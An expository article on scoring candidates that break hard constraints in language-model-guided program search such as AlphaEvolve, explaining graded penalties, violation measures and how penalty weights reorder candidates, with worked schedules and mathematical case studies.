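# Penalty Terms in Place of Hard Constraints in Program Search

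## Program search and the scoring of candidates that break a rule

Program search solves problems by having a computer write many programs, run and score each one, and build further programs from those that score well. Researchers have used it to find faster algorithms, tighter packings of shapes, new mathematical constructions and scheduling rules for data centres. An answer to such a problem usually has to meet some condition, called a *hard constraint*, whatever its other merits. In a packing of circles, for instance, no two circles may overlap. Searches produce many programs that break a hard constraint, and whoever designs the search has to decide how to score them.

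The simplest policy is to reject every candidate that breaks a rule. This keeps rule-breakers from winning, but it treats a program that narrowly broke a rule the same as one with useless output, and it leaves almost nothing to rank when nearly every program fails. The search can instead subtract a penalty term, which grows with the size of the violation, from the program's score. Mathematicians and engineers have used penalty terms since the 1940s.

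### The search loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a prominent system of this type, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, boil its loop down to six lines of pseudocode. Spelled out a little, it runs like this:

1. A database holds a population of candidate programs with their scores. A *candidate program* is one that the search proposes and then scores, by running it or by checking its output.
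2. The search picks a parent from the database, plus a few other programs to serve as inspiration. The pick is partly random and favours high scores.
3. A language model receives all of these in its prompt and writes an edit to the parent's code. The edited program is the child.
4. The *evaluator*, a fixed piece of code that the user supplies, runs the child and returns its score.
5. The child goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

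*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as common to all existing systems, although *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes one that keeps a single champion and no population. The cycle repeats until the time budget runs out, a program reaches the target score or the population hits its maximum size. To keep the programs varied, many systems also divide the population into islands, groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Older evolutionary methods differ mostly at step 3, where they use a mutation operator to change the candidate at random instead of having a model write a deliberate edit.

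Most iterations in such a run contribute nothing to the final result. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search frameworks, and traced each run's best program back through its parents to the starting program. The chain had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on competitive-programming tasks. Some of this waste is a necessary part of exploring, but it still matters when evaluation is slow. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate, and a bare "failed" gives the search little information for that much computation.

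### The score's two jobs

A system built on a language model uses the score to select programs at step 2 and includes it as text in the prompt at step 3. AlphaEvolve's prompts include a line of scores above each earlier program. The system prompt in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) gives the model the explicit goal of maximising the combined score.

In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) separated the effect of using scores to choose programs for the prompt from the effect of showing those scores in it. They ran the AlphaEvolve framework on five tasks in three versions: the standard one, one that still chose the best programs but hid their scores, and one that showed the scores but chose programs at random. Hiding the scores made little difference. The result fell from 2.642 to 2.578 on a black-box optimisation task and rose from 0.897 to 0.911 on a task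 about efficient convolution (a common operation in signal processing). Choosing programs at random lowered the results much more, to 1.429 and 0.550 on the same two tasks. The other three tasks showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

The evidence is limited to five tasks and two small models, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini. If the pattern holds, how a scoring rule ranks failed programs matters more than the score shown beside each one, because the ranking determines which code the model receives.

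The prompts in *EvoRank* (2026), a system that evolves ranking software, include each program's source code and evaluator feedback as well as its scores. An error message can explain a failure far better than a number. But under score-based selection, a program with a terrible score seldom becomes a parent, so its code and error message seldom reach the model. A system can avoid this problem by handling failures separately. *ATLAS* (2026), which describes a search for optimisation algorithms, does so with a repair step that receives failure counts and summaries of the errors.

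### Rules about the program and rules about its output

A candidate can fail because the program itself is defective, or because it runs correctly but its output breaks a rule. Constraints on the program include that it compiles, contains the function the evaluator calls, and finishes in time without running out of memory. Constraints on the output apply to the object the program builds. For example, when AlphaEvolve searches for the largest graph (a network of points and links) with a given property, the constraint is that the graph has the property, and the objective is to maximise its size. The evaluator runs the program to obtain a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

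*ATLAS* separates programs that fail to execute from programs that violate a constraint, because the latter have executed successfully and the fault lies in the solution they returned. Both kinds of failure can be common. The circle-packing system checks the output by testing every packing with zero tolerance for overlap. When its developers tried the same approach on mixed-integer programming, a family of optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, 75% of the attempts failed at code generation, before any solution could be evaluated.

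The distinction matters because a penalty depends on measuring how badly a candidate breaks a rule. In an illegal packing, the overlap can be measured. Two circles of radius 3 and 2 need their centres at least 5 apart, so the overlap is 0.1 if the centres are 4.9 apart and 4 if they are 1 apart. A program that does not compile produces no packing to measure, and it is hard to say in what sense one syntax error is closer to a working program than another. Time limits fall between these cases. An evaluator that stops every program at 60 seconds cannot distinguish one that needs 61 seconds from one stuck in an endless loop, even though the first may need only a minor speed-up.

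### Objective, violation and penalised score

A candidate is *feasible* if it meets all the hard constraints and *infeasible* if it breaks at least one. The *objective*, written f, is the quantity to maximise among feasible candidates. The *violation measure*, written v, is zero for a feasible candidate and grows the further a candidate is from being feasible.

The standard way to compute v starts with constraints in algebraic form. If the rule is that some quantity g must not exceed zero, the violation is max(0, g), which is zero when the rule holds and the size of the excess when it does not. If the rule is that a quantity h must equal zero, the violation is |h|, usually with a small tolerance because computed numbers rarely hit zero exactly. With several constraints, one can add up the violations or count the broken rules. A count treats a delivery that is an hour late the same as one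 that is a month late, while a sum of delays distinguishes them. Chehouri, Younes and colleagues (2016), in *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor*, compute both the sum and the count, and they first rescale the constraints so that a breach in kilograms does not outweigh a breach in millimetres because of its units.

Given f and v, there are two basic ways to score an infeasible candidate.

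A *hard gate* ignores the size of v. It either excludes infeasible candidates from selection or gives them all the same very low score, called a *failure score*. The search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) applies a gate to storage, adding a program to the archive only if it passes the second stage of evaluation. Failure scores vary in size. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a program's main output is a grid of zeros and ones, which scores −1 if it contains a forbidden pattern. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) rejects a score of minus infinity for incorrect programs because it "does not allow close-to-working ideas to survive".

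A *graded penalty* uses the size of v. In its plainest form the search maximises the *penalised score*

f − λv

where λ (lambda) is the *penalty weight*, the factor that converts violation into lost score. If λ is 10, each unit of violation costs ten points of objective. A feasible candidate has v = 0 and keeps its full f whatever the weight.

Higher scores are better here, as in AlphaEvolve. Much of the older literature minimises a cost instead, so it adds the penalty rather than subtracting it, but the logic is the same.

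### Four schedules

Suppose each candidate program outputs a one-week schedule for a workshop. The objective f is the value, in points, of the work the schedule completes. The hard constraint is that no order may miss its deadline, and v is the number of deadlines missed. The search has produced four candidates, and the failure score is −1000.

| Candidate | Objective f | Missed deadlines v | Feasible | Score under a hard gate | Penalised score |
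|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | yes | 70 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 1 | no | −1000 | 90 − λ |
| C | 95 | 5 | no | −1000 | 95 − 5λ |
| D | 40 | 1 | no | −1000 | 40 − λ |

A is the only one of the four that the workshop could use. B completes much more work than A and misses only one deadline, so moving one order might be enough to repair it. C completes slightly more than B but misses deadlines for five customers. D, like B, misses only one deadline, but it completes less than half as much work. A programmer who had to improve one of the three failures would probably start with B.

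A hard gate passes none of this information to the search. The evaluator may well have computed f and v for all three candidates, but the gate discards both values and returns −1000 for each, which shows only that B, C and D failed. A rule that picks parents by score therefore has no basis for preferring B to D, and a model that sees the scores in its prompt cannot tell from them which candidate nearly succeeded.

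When A is in the database, the search can start from it. Early in a hard problem the database may not contain a candidate like A, and then every candidate has the same score and selection is effectively random. Feedback is called *sparse* when almost all candidates have the same score, so the scores cannot guide the search. The penalised score gives B, C and D different values, in an order that depends on λ.

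### Where penalties came from

Historians of the method usually start with the mathematician Richard Courant. In an address of May 1941, which appeared in print in 1943, Courant, in *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, considered a stretched membrane, something like a drumhead, whose resting shape is the one that minimises its energy. Clamping the rim is a hard constraint: the membrane's height u must be zero all along the edge. Courant left the edge free and added to the energy a term γ∫u² ds, which charges for every bit of edge that strays from zero. In present-day terms the integral is the violation measure and γ is the penalty weight. At the edge, the solution then satisfies

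∂u/∂n − γu = 0

where ∂u/∂n is the slope of the membrane going inward from the rim. As γ grows without limit, this condition turns into u = 0, the clamped rim. Courant drew a general moral from it, that rigid constraints are "only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces".

Carroll in 1961 and Fiacco and McCormick in 1966 developed the idea into a general tool for optimisation. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, distinguishes two forms. With interior penalties, the search starts from a feasible solution, and the penalty grows very large near the edge of the permitted region to keep the search inside. Exterior penalties, such as f − λv, let the search start outside the region and guide it in. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which develops populations of candidate solutions through selection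 and variation, mostly adopted exterior penalties because finding one feasible starting point is already very hard for many of their problems.

Users of evolution strategies, a branch of that field that works mainly on numerical problems, discarded infeasible candidates instead of penalizing them. This practice came to be known as the *death penalty*. Coello Coello notes that it is easy to implement and takes little computation, but that if the initial population contains no feasible candidate, all its members have the same fitness and the search stagnates.

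Michalewicz's mid-1990s paper *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* reported a test of the death penalty, which rejects infeasible solutions, on five numerical problems whose feasible regions made up at most 0.5% of the search space. The death penalty did worse than the other methods in the survey, even though it had the advantage of starting from a feasible population. Michalewicz took this to confirm a 1989 remark by Richardson and colleagues that infeasible solutions "should provide information and not just be thrown away".

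It is less clear how far this applies to programs. The problems in that test had numerical variables, where a small change to a candidate usually makes a small change to its violation. Jiang and colleagues point out that the space of programs has no natural notion of nearness, and that correctness requirements make scores change abruptly. One wrong character can turn an excellent program into one that crashes. A graded penalty helps only if programs that nearly meet the constraints are, often enough, a few edits away from programs that fully meet them.

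## How graded penalties give the search something to follow

A puzzle with ten switches shows how many tries a graded score can save. Each switch has one correct setting, and the hard constraint is that all ten are correct. A random guess gets each switch right with probability 1/2, and all ten right once in 1,024 tries on average. If the evaluator returns only "pass" or "fail", a search cannot do better than this.

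Now let the evaluator return v, the number of wrong switches. The search starts with five wrong, which is typical of a random guess. At each step it flips one switch at random and keeps the change only if v has fallen. The fewer wrong switches remain, the longer it takes to hit one:

| Wrong switches | Chance that a flip is a repair | Average steps to the next repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/10 | 2 |
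| 4 | 4/10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2/10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1/10 | 10 |

The total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 23 steps.

The search is faster because it uses the count, not because it flips one switch at a time. Pass-or-fail scoring gives a one-switch search no basis for rejecting a bad flip, so it moves at random. From the same start, it needs about 1,178 steps on average, slightly more than pure guessing. The count's advantage over guessing also grows quickly as conditions are added. With 20 switches, guessing takes over a million tries, while the search that uses the count takes about 59 steps when it starts with ten switches wrong.

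In a program search, the candidate program itself often takes most of these small steps. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode. In this mode, each candidate program is a search procedure with a time budget of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of objects. A graded score can guide both the model as it rewrites the procedure and the procedure as it changes the object.

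One problem given to AlphaEvolve used the penalised score in its simplest form. The task was to pick as many whole numbers up to N as possible so that the product of any two, plus 1, is always divisible by a square larger than 1. The score was the fraction of numbers picked, minus 1 for each pair that broke this rule. Since the fraction never exceeds 1, any set with a positive score had to be valid. AlphaEvolve easily found the best known answer, which is every number that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 25.

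### When repairs collide

A graded score works unusually well on the switch puzzle because the switches are independent, so repairing one never damages another. In the workshop from the previous section, suppose that two orders are due on Tuesday and the machine can finish only one of them by then. Swapping them meets one deadline and misses the other, so v stays at 1. Lowering v may require rebuilding half the week, passing through schedules that miss three or four deadlines. A search that accepts only reductions in v would reject those intermediate schedules and so never reach the better one.

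A measure can also lead the search away from the answer. Suppose all ten switches have to be on, and v is zero for that setting but otherwise equals one plus the number of switches that are on. A search that starts with five on lowers v by turning switches off. It ends with all ten off and v = 1, and it stays there because any single flip raises v to 2. Here the graded score is worse than none, since random guessing would still find the answer in about 1,024 tries.

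If v only records whether a candidate is feasible, every infeasible candidate loses the same amount, λ. Unlike a single failure score, this penalty still lets the search rank infeasible candidates by their objective, but the ranking doesn't reflect how close each one came to being feasible. Schedule C would rank above B despite missing four more deadlines. In the switch puzzle, all candidates have the same objective, so with a yes-or-no v the search again takes 1,178 steps.

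### What a violation measure needs

For a graded penalty to help, v has to vary among infeasible candidates, decrease along some path to a feasible one, and be quick to compute. Such a measure can be hard to design. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to find gadgets, small graphs that form part of proofs that a problem is hard to solve even approximately. They think the evaluator must score every structure, valid or not, and that an invalid structure's score should reflect "how far from the constraint boundary the current structure lies". They consider designing this score the part that demands the most creativity and expertise.

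For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points, Nagda and colleagues had to rewrite the hardness proof before they could score a gadget alone. Earlier proofs analysed the gadget together with everything built around it. In the new proof, the strength of the result depended on quantities that a program could compute from the gadget. AlphaEvolve then found a gadget whose cost is 10 when the equation it encodes holds and at least 11 when it does not, compared with 13 and 14 for the previous best. The difference of 1 is larger relative to these smaller costs. Nagda and colleagues proved it NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest, improving on the earlier 117/116.

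The need for variation is clear in the problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, or minus infinity if any two cylinders overlap. Two cylinders touch only when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so a pair adds nothing to the count at a distance of either 2.3 or 2.01. At 1.99 the cylinders overlap, and the whole arrangement scores minus infinity.

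Georgiev and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve minimise the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between the axes. A pair contributes 0.09 at a distance of 2.3 and 0.0001 at either 2.01 or 1.99, so the score improves with each small move towards contact from either side. AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Earlier researchers had used about four months of processor time on one solution and a month on another, but they also proved that their solutions were exact, and a tiny sum does not prove that. Georgiev and colleagues judged that scoring by distance made the search faster and more successful than counting contacts, but they give no results for the counting version and say only that continuous scores did better "in some cases".

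For eight cylinders the sum never fell below 0.003. The search is probably not at fault, because an arrangement of eight has 28 pairs that must touch but only 26 adjustable quantities. An arrangement of seven has 21 pairs and 22 adjustable quantities. A small v suggests that a feasible candidate is near only if a feasible candidate exists.

The same group's attempt on the "happy ending" problem shows this more clearly. The goal was to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points in the plane, no three on a line, so that no k of them form a convex polygon, and v was the number of such polygons. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found arrangements with exactly one such polygon, but none with zero. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for k = 4, 5 and 6. In those cases the search had reached the minimum, but its score was the same as that of a candidate that needed only one more repair.

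Scoring speed matters because the inner search computes the score over and over. Scoring a gadget for MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into k groups with as many edges as possible between groups, requires solving a small case of that problem exactly. Each extra variable multiplies the work by about k. Larger gadgets generally gave better results, but with a brute-force evaluator and k = 3, AlphaEvolve slowed badly at 11 variables. Nagda and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve rewrite the scoring code as well. The new code was about 10,000 times faster, which allowed gadgets of 14 variables for k = 3 and 19 for k = 4. They rechecked the final gadgets by brute force in case the fast code was wrong.

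Even then, scoring a 19-variable gadget took about a second, and AlphaEvolve needed much longer to write a program that found any useful gadget. The starting program that Nagda and colleagues print makes random changes to a gadget for 1,000 seconds and keeps the improvements. That is enough time for about a thousand changes at one second per score, compared with a million at one millisecond.

### Counting violations on a test set

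Some hard constraints cover infinitely many cases, so v can only be a count over a sample. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) addresses a problem of this type. A shape defined by polynomial equations can have singularities, points where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip, and geometers try to remove them through repeated transformations called blow-ups. To prove that the process ends, they want a ranking function, whose value is computed from the current singularity, keeps falling, and cannot fall forever. Nobody has found a general one for number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some fixed number of times gives 0.

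Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for a function that ranks singularities in a simplified simulation. Each candidate program computed a rank from 26 numerical features of a singularity. The evaluator followed each test singularity through up to 30 blow-ups and added to the penalty v whenever the rank failed to behave as required. Programs that crashed or returned invalid numbers received a large fixed penalty, so the scoring was graded only for working programs.

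In the first few runs, some programs got good scores by using signals that change with time, such as the number of exceptional divisors (by-products of the blow-ups) created so far. A rank based on a step counter can fall at every step whatever happens to the singularity, so it can score perfectly without measuring progress. To prevent this, Bérczi limited the programs' inputs and checked that identical inputs always gave identical ranks.

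The early evaluators also required the rank to fall at every blow-up. In positive characteristic even sensible ranks stall for a while, so this rule made it nearly impossible for the search to advance. Bérczi loosened it so that the best rank so far had to improve at least once every five steps. That helped, but it is weak evidence for penalties because it changed the hard constraint itself, not just the penalty for breaking it.

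A graded count was not enough for the first test set, which mixed 84 singularities of many kinds, in several dimensions and characteristics. After a long run, the best program had solved only 14 of them and still had 1,668 violations. Bérczi attributes this to the cases having incompatible requirements and failing for different reasons. Although v could still fall a long way, a change that suited one family of singularities did not suit another. The workshop had the same problem with Tuesday on a smaller scale.

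Bérczi then narrowed the test set to 71 related cases, all in dimension 4 and characteristic 3. After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve had a ranking function with zero violations. Another run, lasting 24 hours, produced one whose ranks were lists of whole numbers, again with zero violations. Whole numbers matter because such ranks cannot keep falling forever.

At zero the search had nothing left to follow, although the real condition was still unmet. With the help of GPT-5.2 Pro, Bérczi found a singularity outside the test set on which the whole-number rank stalled for too long. Bérczi added it, along with other difficult cases, to make a set of 100, and changed the score to

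2 × (cases solved) − Σ tanh(vᵢ/10)

where vᵢ is the number of violations on case i. The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off just below 1. Five violations on a case cost 0.46 points, 30 cost 0.995 and 50 cost 0.9999. Cases that are nearly solved therefore still reward each repair, while a hopeless case scores almost the same however bad it is. Starting from the previous solution, AlphaEvolve reached zero violations on all 100 cases in about four hours.

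Bérczi only conjectures that the new function works beyond those 100 cases. It is also unclear how much the grading helped, because no comparison run scored each case as simply solved or unsolved. The counterexample probably mattered as much as the formula, because it gave the search a nonzero v again.

### Where rejection was enough

In another part of the same paper, Nagda and colleagues succeeded without following their own advice. They wanted Ramanujan graphs, which in a technical sense are as well mixed as a graph can be. The definition uses a graph's eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the table of which vertices are joined. If every vertex has d edges, the largest eigenvalue is d, and the graph is Ramanujan when all the others lie between −2√(d−1) and 2√(d−1). Among such graphs, they searched for one with a large cut, a division of the vertices into two groups with as many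 edges as possible between them.

The evaluator gave a score of minus infinity to every graph that was not Ramanujan and scored the others by the share of edges that crossed the cut. With four edges per vertex, AlphaEvolve found a graph of 124 vertices in which 226 of the 248 edges cross, or 91.1%, compared with the previous record of 87.5%. A related search, for large sets of vertices with no edges among them, produced a graph of 163 vertices with 74 in the set. The best earlier graphs had at most 12 vertices.

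The search did not need a graded measure, although one was available. To test a graph, the evaluator has to check whether any eigenvalue breaks the limit, and the size of the excess could have served as v.

Part of the answer is that feasible or nearly feasible graphs are easy to find. Friedman proved that nearly all large random graphs with d edges at every vertex have eigenvalues within the limit plus an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem does not establish how many fall strictly within the limit, but a search that begins with random graphs starts close to feasible ones. In Michalewicz's test problems, by contrast, feasible candidates were rare and rejection did badly.

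The objective was also graded. Nagda and colleagues had each program output a graph and a proposed cut, so the evaluator only had to count the crossing edges instead of finding the best cut, which would have taken exponential time. Moving one vertex to the other side of the cut changes the count a little, so once the search has a feasible graph, it can improve the score in small steps.

The objective and the constraint conflict mainly late in that climb. If a share α of the edges crosses the cut, the smallest eigenvalue is at most d(1 − 2α). With d = 4, this upper bound is 0 for a cut of 50%, −3 for the old record of 87.5%, and about −3.29 for the new record. The limit is about −3.46.

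In the starting program that Nagda and colleagues print for gadgets, the inner search calls a scoring function that the language model is allowed to edit. If the graph search had the same layout, a candidate program could have used a graded measure internally even though the outer evaluator returned minus infinity. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence that a search can work without graded information.

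Georgiev and colleagues found something similar with a packing problem, where the goal is to fit n non-overlapping squares inside a unit square with the largest possible total side length. Any illegal arrangement scored minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but missed them for some larger values. Here too a feasible start is easy to find, since small squares placed well apart are legal, and the total side length can then guide the search.

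### When a fast check was not enough

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For about twenty years, 668 × 668 was the smallest size for which nobody knew whether one existed. Nagda and colleagues tried to build one with AlphaEvolve and failed. There are 2^446,224 possible grids of that size, but checking one takes only about 223,000 bitwise multiplications by their count. They also failed at 428 × 428, even though a 2005 construction is freely available online.

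A constraint that is quick to check may not give the search a useful measure. One simple graded v for this problem squares the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements for each pair of rows, then adds up the squares. It is zero only for a Hadamard matrix. But repairs to different pairs interfere with each other about as much as they can. Each sign takes part in the comparison of its row with all 667 others, so flipping it changes 667 differences by 2 each, and a grid one flip away from perfect has 667 faulty pairs. Nagda and colleagues do not say how they scored imperfect grids, so their failure could reflect a poor measure, a hard landscape or both.

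In August 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced matrices for size 668 and the eleven other open sizes below 2,000. They published the matrices but not the method. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, analyzed the matrices and found that the one of size 668 is built from four sequences of 166 signs plus a simple border, which leaves 664 signs to choose instead of 446,224.

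The conditions shrink too. Take a sequence a₀, a₁, … and a shift s, multiply each sign by the one s places further on (wrapping round at the end), and add up the products to get P(s). For every shift other than zero, the four sequences' values of P(s) must add up to −4. Shifts of s and 166 − s give the same value, so there are 83 equations to satisfy, where the full grid has 222,778 pairs of rows. A natural violation measure would be

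v = Σ (P₁(s) + P₂(s) + P₃(s) + P₄(s) + 4)², summed over s = 1 to 83.

One flip still affects many of these equations at once, so fixing one can break others, but the search space is vastly smaller. It is not known whether the discoverers minimised anything like this v. Alpöge credited Anthropic's Claude with a part in the work, and the blog post *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) offers a "rough guess" that an automated loop optimised some measure of "Hadamard-ness" until it found an exact solution.

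Smaller sizes are better documented. In *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*, Williamson, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin (2026) searched for matrices of sizes between 100 and 250 that are also built from four sequences, using Fourier methods to score candidates quickly. In the harder cases, local search from random starting points failed even with the compact form and the fast score. It succeeded once they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the results of earlier searches and used it to guide new ones.

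## How the penalty weight reorders the candidates

The size of the penalty weight λ decides which candidates lead the ranking. An infeasible candidate x outranks a feasible candidate y when f(x) − λv(x) is greater than f(y), or equivalently when

f(x) − f(y) > λv(x)

A candidate x that violates the constraint ranks above a feasible candidate y if its advantage in the objective, f(x) − f(y), is larger than its penalty, λv(x). Their order reverses at λ = (f(x) − f(y)) / v(x).

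In the workshop example, schedule B completes 20 points more work than A and misses one deadline, so it outranks A until λ reaches 20. C completes 25 points more than A but misses five deadlines, so A passes it at λ = 25/5 = 5. For two infeasible schedules, the crossing point is the difference in f divided by the difference in v. B passes C at 5/4 = 1.25, and D passes C at 55/4 = 13.75. D never passes A or B, because it completes less work than either and misses at least as many deadlines.

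| Weight λ | Order, best first | Scores in that order at a sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.25 | C, B, A, D | 90, 89, 70, 39 (λ = 1) |
| 1.25 to 5 | B, C, A, D | 87, 80, 70, 37 (λ = 3) |
| 5 to 13.75 | B, A, C, D | 80, 70, 45, 30 (λ = 10) |
| 13.75 to 20 | B, A, D, C | 75, 70, 25, 20 (λ = 15) |
| above 20 | A, B, D, C | 70, 65, 15, −30 (λ = 25) |

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, analysed penalties through crossing points like these. They sort the candidates by penalised score and compare each pair of neighbours. If one neighbour has the better objective and the other the smaller violation, the pair has a critical weight, below which the objective decides their order and above which the violation does. When λ is below every critical weight, the search ranks by the objective alone, which they call under-penalisation. When λ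 is above every critical weight, the violation decides the order of every such pair, which is over-penalisation. For the four schedules, under-penalisation occurs when λ is below 1.25 and over-penalisation when it is above 20.

Between the limits, the order depends on both the objective and the violation. Runarsson and Yao suggest measuring their balance by counting how many neighbouring pairs each one decides. At λ = 10, the order is B, A, C, D. The objective decides two of the three pairs, B above A and C above D, and the violation decides the other, A above C.

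The limits on λ can change during the search. If the search finds a feasible schedule worth 85 points, B outranks the new schedule only when λ is below 5, so a weight of 10 no longer puts B first. Runarsson and Yao note that both limits depend on the problem and can change from one generation to the next. They proposed a partly random ranking method that needs no weight.

A penalty that is too low does the more obvious damage. At λ = 1 the search builds on C, and any edit that misses another deadline but gains more than one point of work raises the score further. Chehouri and colleagues warn that too low a penalty keeps the search in the infeasible region, while too high a penalty keeps it inside the feasible region and unable to approach the border.

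B may be right to lead, because it is probably the best schedule to improve, even though the workshop can't use it as it stands. A system that records f and v separately can build on B and still return A as its answer. The ranking is a problem only if the system returns whichever candidate has the highest penalised score.

### How large is large enough

Some weight usually guarantees that a feasible candidate comes first. Let f_max be the largest objective value of any candidate, f* the best value of any feasible one, and v_min the smallest violation above zero. A sufficient weight is

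λ > (f_max − f*) / v_min

An infeasible candidate has an objective of at most f_max and a penalty of at least λv_min, so its penalised score is at most f_max − λv_min, which is below f*.

For the four schedules, the formula gives a penalty weight of (95 − 70)/1 = 25, although 20 is enough. The formula overshoots because it combines C's objective with B's violation, and no schedule has both.

Ranking every feasible candidate above every infeasible one requires a larger λ. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) sets this stricter requirement. For example, a feasible schedule worth only 30 points would rank below B until λ reached 60. The stricter requirement is unnecessary when the search only has to find the best feasible candidate.

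For some problems, we can derive a sufficient penalty weight in advance from the problem's structure. The weighted vertex cover problem asks for the set of vertices with the lowest total vertex weight that touches every edge of a graph. *QROSS* (2021) gives the condition that the penalty weight exceed the largest vertex weight. If a set leaves an edge untouched, adding one of that edge's endpoints increases the total by at most the largest vertex weight and removes at least one penalty, so the original set can't be optimal.

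The same argument works for the score that Georgiev and colleagues gave to sets of whole numbers up to N, which was the fraction of numbers picked minus 1 for each pair that broke the rule. Dropping one number from a bad pair lowers the fraction by 1/N and removes at least one penalty. Any weight above 1/N would therefore have ranked a valid set first, so their weight of 1 was far more than enough.

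Such an argument is seldom possible in program search. The formula requires f*, which the search is trying to find. It also requires f_max, and candidates that violate the constraints can reach enormous objective values. For example, if only the penalty discourages circles from overlapping, a program can return circles of any size.

The smallest violation is also a problem, because it depends on how the designer writes the constraint. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, worked out an exact case with bit strings and two objectives. In some positions, switching a bit on adds 1 to the first objective and subtracts 1 from the second. The search maximises the first objective, with a penalty that grows as the second falls further below a required level ε. Zheng's guarantee requires a penalty weight above 1/(ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉), where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up to a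 whole number.

If ε is 6, any weight above 1 is enough. If ε is 5.1, the same strings are feasible, because the second objective is always a whole number. But the weight now has to exceed 10, since a string that scores 5 on the second objective misses ε by only 0.1 instead of 1.

*Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that uses only quantities one can often compute. Adapted to a search that maximises, it replaces f* with the value of any known feasible candidate, and f_max with an upper limit on the objective. Neither replacement can lower the bound, so it stays safe. If the workshop's orders are worth 120 points in total and the search has already found A, worth 70, any weight above 120 − 70 = 50 is enough.

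This still requires one feasible candidate, which the searches that most need a penalty may not have. Alessandroni and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is hard for some problems. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient weight is NP-hard in general.

### The cost of a very large weight

Too small a weight lets rule-breakers win, but an enormous one makes differences in work small relative to the scores. At λ = 1,000, B scores −910, D −960 and C −4,905. The 50 points of work that separate B from D are about 5% of either score. At a weight of a million, they are 0.005%. At 10²⁰, B and D tie exactly, because a computer's standard arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits.

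If v is finer-grained, the poor near-miss can rank above the good one. Suppose v counts hours of lateness, and B's late order is 11 hours late while D's is 10. D then ranks above B for any weight over 50, although it completes less than half as much work and is only an hour less late. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, object similarly to rules that always put feasible candidates first, because such rules rank a slightly infeasible candidate with a much better objective below every feasible one.

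Much of the measured evidence on large weights comes from quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO). In a QUBO problem, every variable is 0 or 1, the score can include products of two variables, and there are no constraints. Some special-purpose and quantum computers accept problems only in this form, so their users have to turn each constraint into a penalty. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) warns that too large a penalty overwhelms the objective and makes it "difficult to distinguish the quality of one solution from another".

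Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, tested different penalty weights on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a machine built for QUBO problems. The test problems were travelling-salesman problems and dividing numbers into groups with equal sums. At low weights the machine returned only infeasible answers. As the weight rose, the answers quite suddenly became mostly feasible, but beyond that point the average quality of the feasible answers got worse. The range of good weights also narrowed as the problems grew. A simple method for choosing a safe weight gave values between about 10⁸ and 10¹⁰, several orders of magnitude above the useful range.

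An oversized weight sometimes does less harm. *Efficient QUBO transformation for Higher Degree Pseudo Boolean Functions* (2021) reports a test in which the calculated minimum weights lay between 1 and 6. With those weights, solutions satisfied 97.71% of the required clauses on average. The figure fell steadily but only slightly as the weight grew, to 97.59% at 25, 97.55% at 100 and 97.42% at 1,000, a weight hundreds of times too large.

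A large weight also stops the search from passing through infeasible candidates to reach feasible ones. Suppose a solution must contain exactly ten items and the search adds or removes one item at a time. Replacing an item then takes two steps, and the candidate in between is infeasible because it has nine or eleven items. Similarly, rebuilding a workshop schedule can mean passing through one that misses a deadline.

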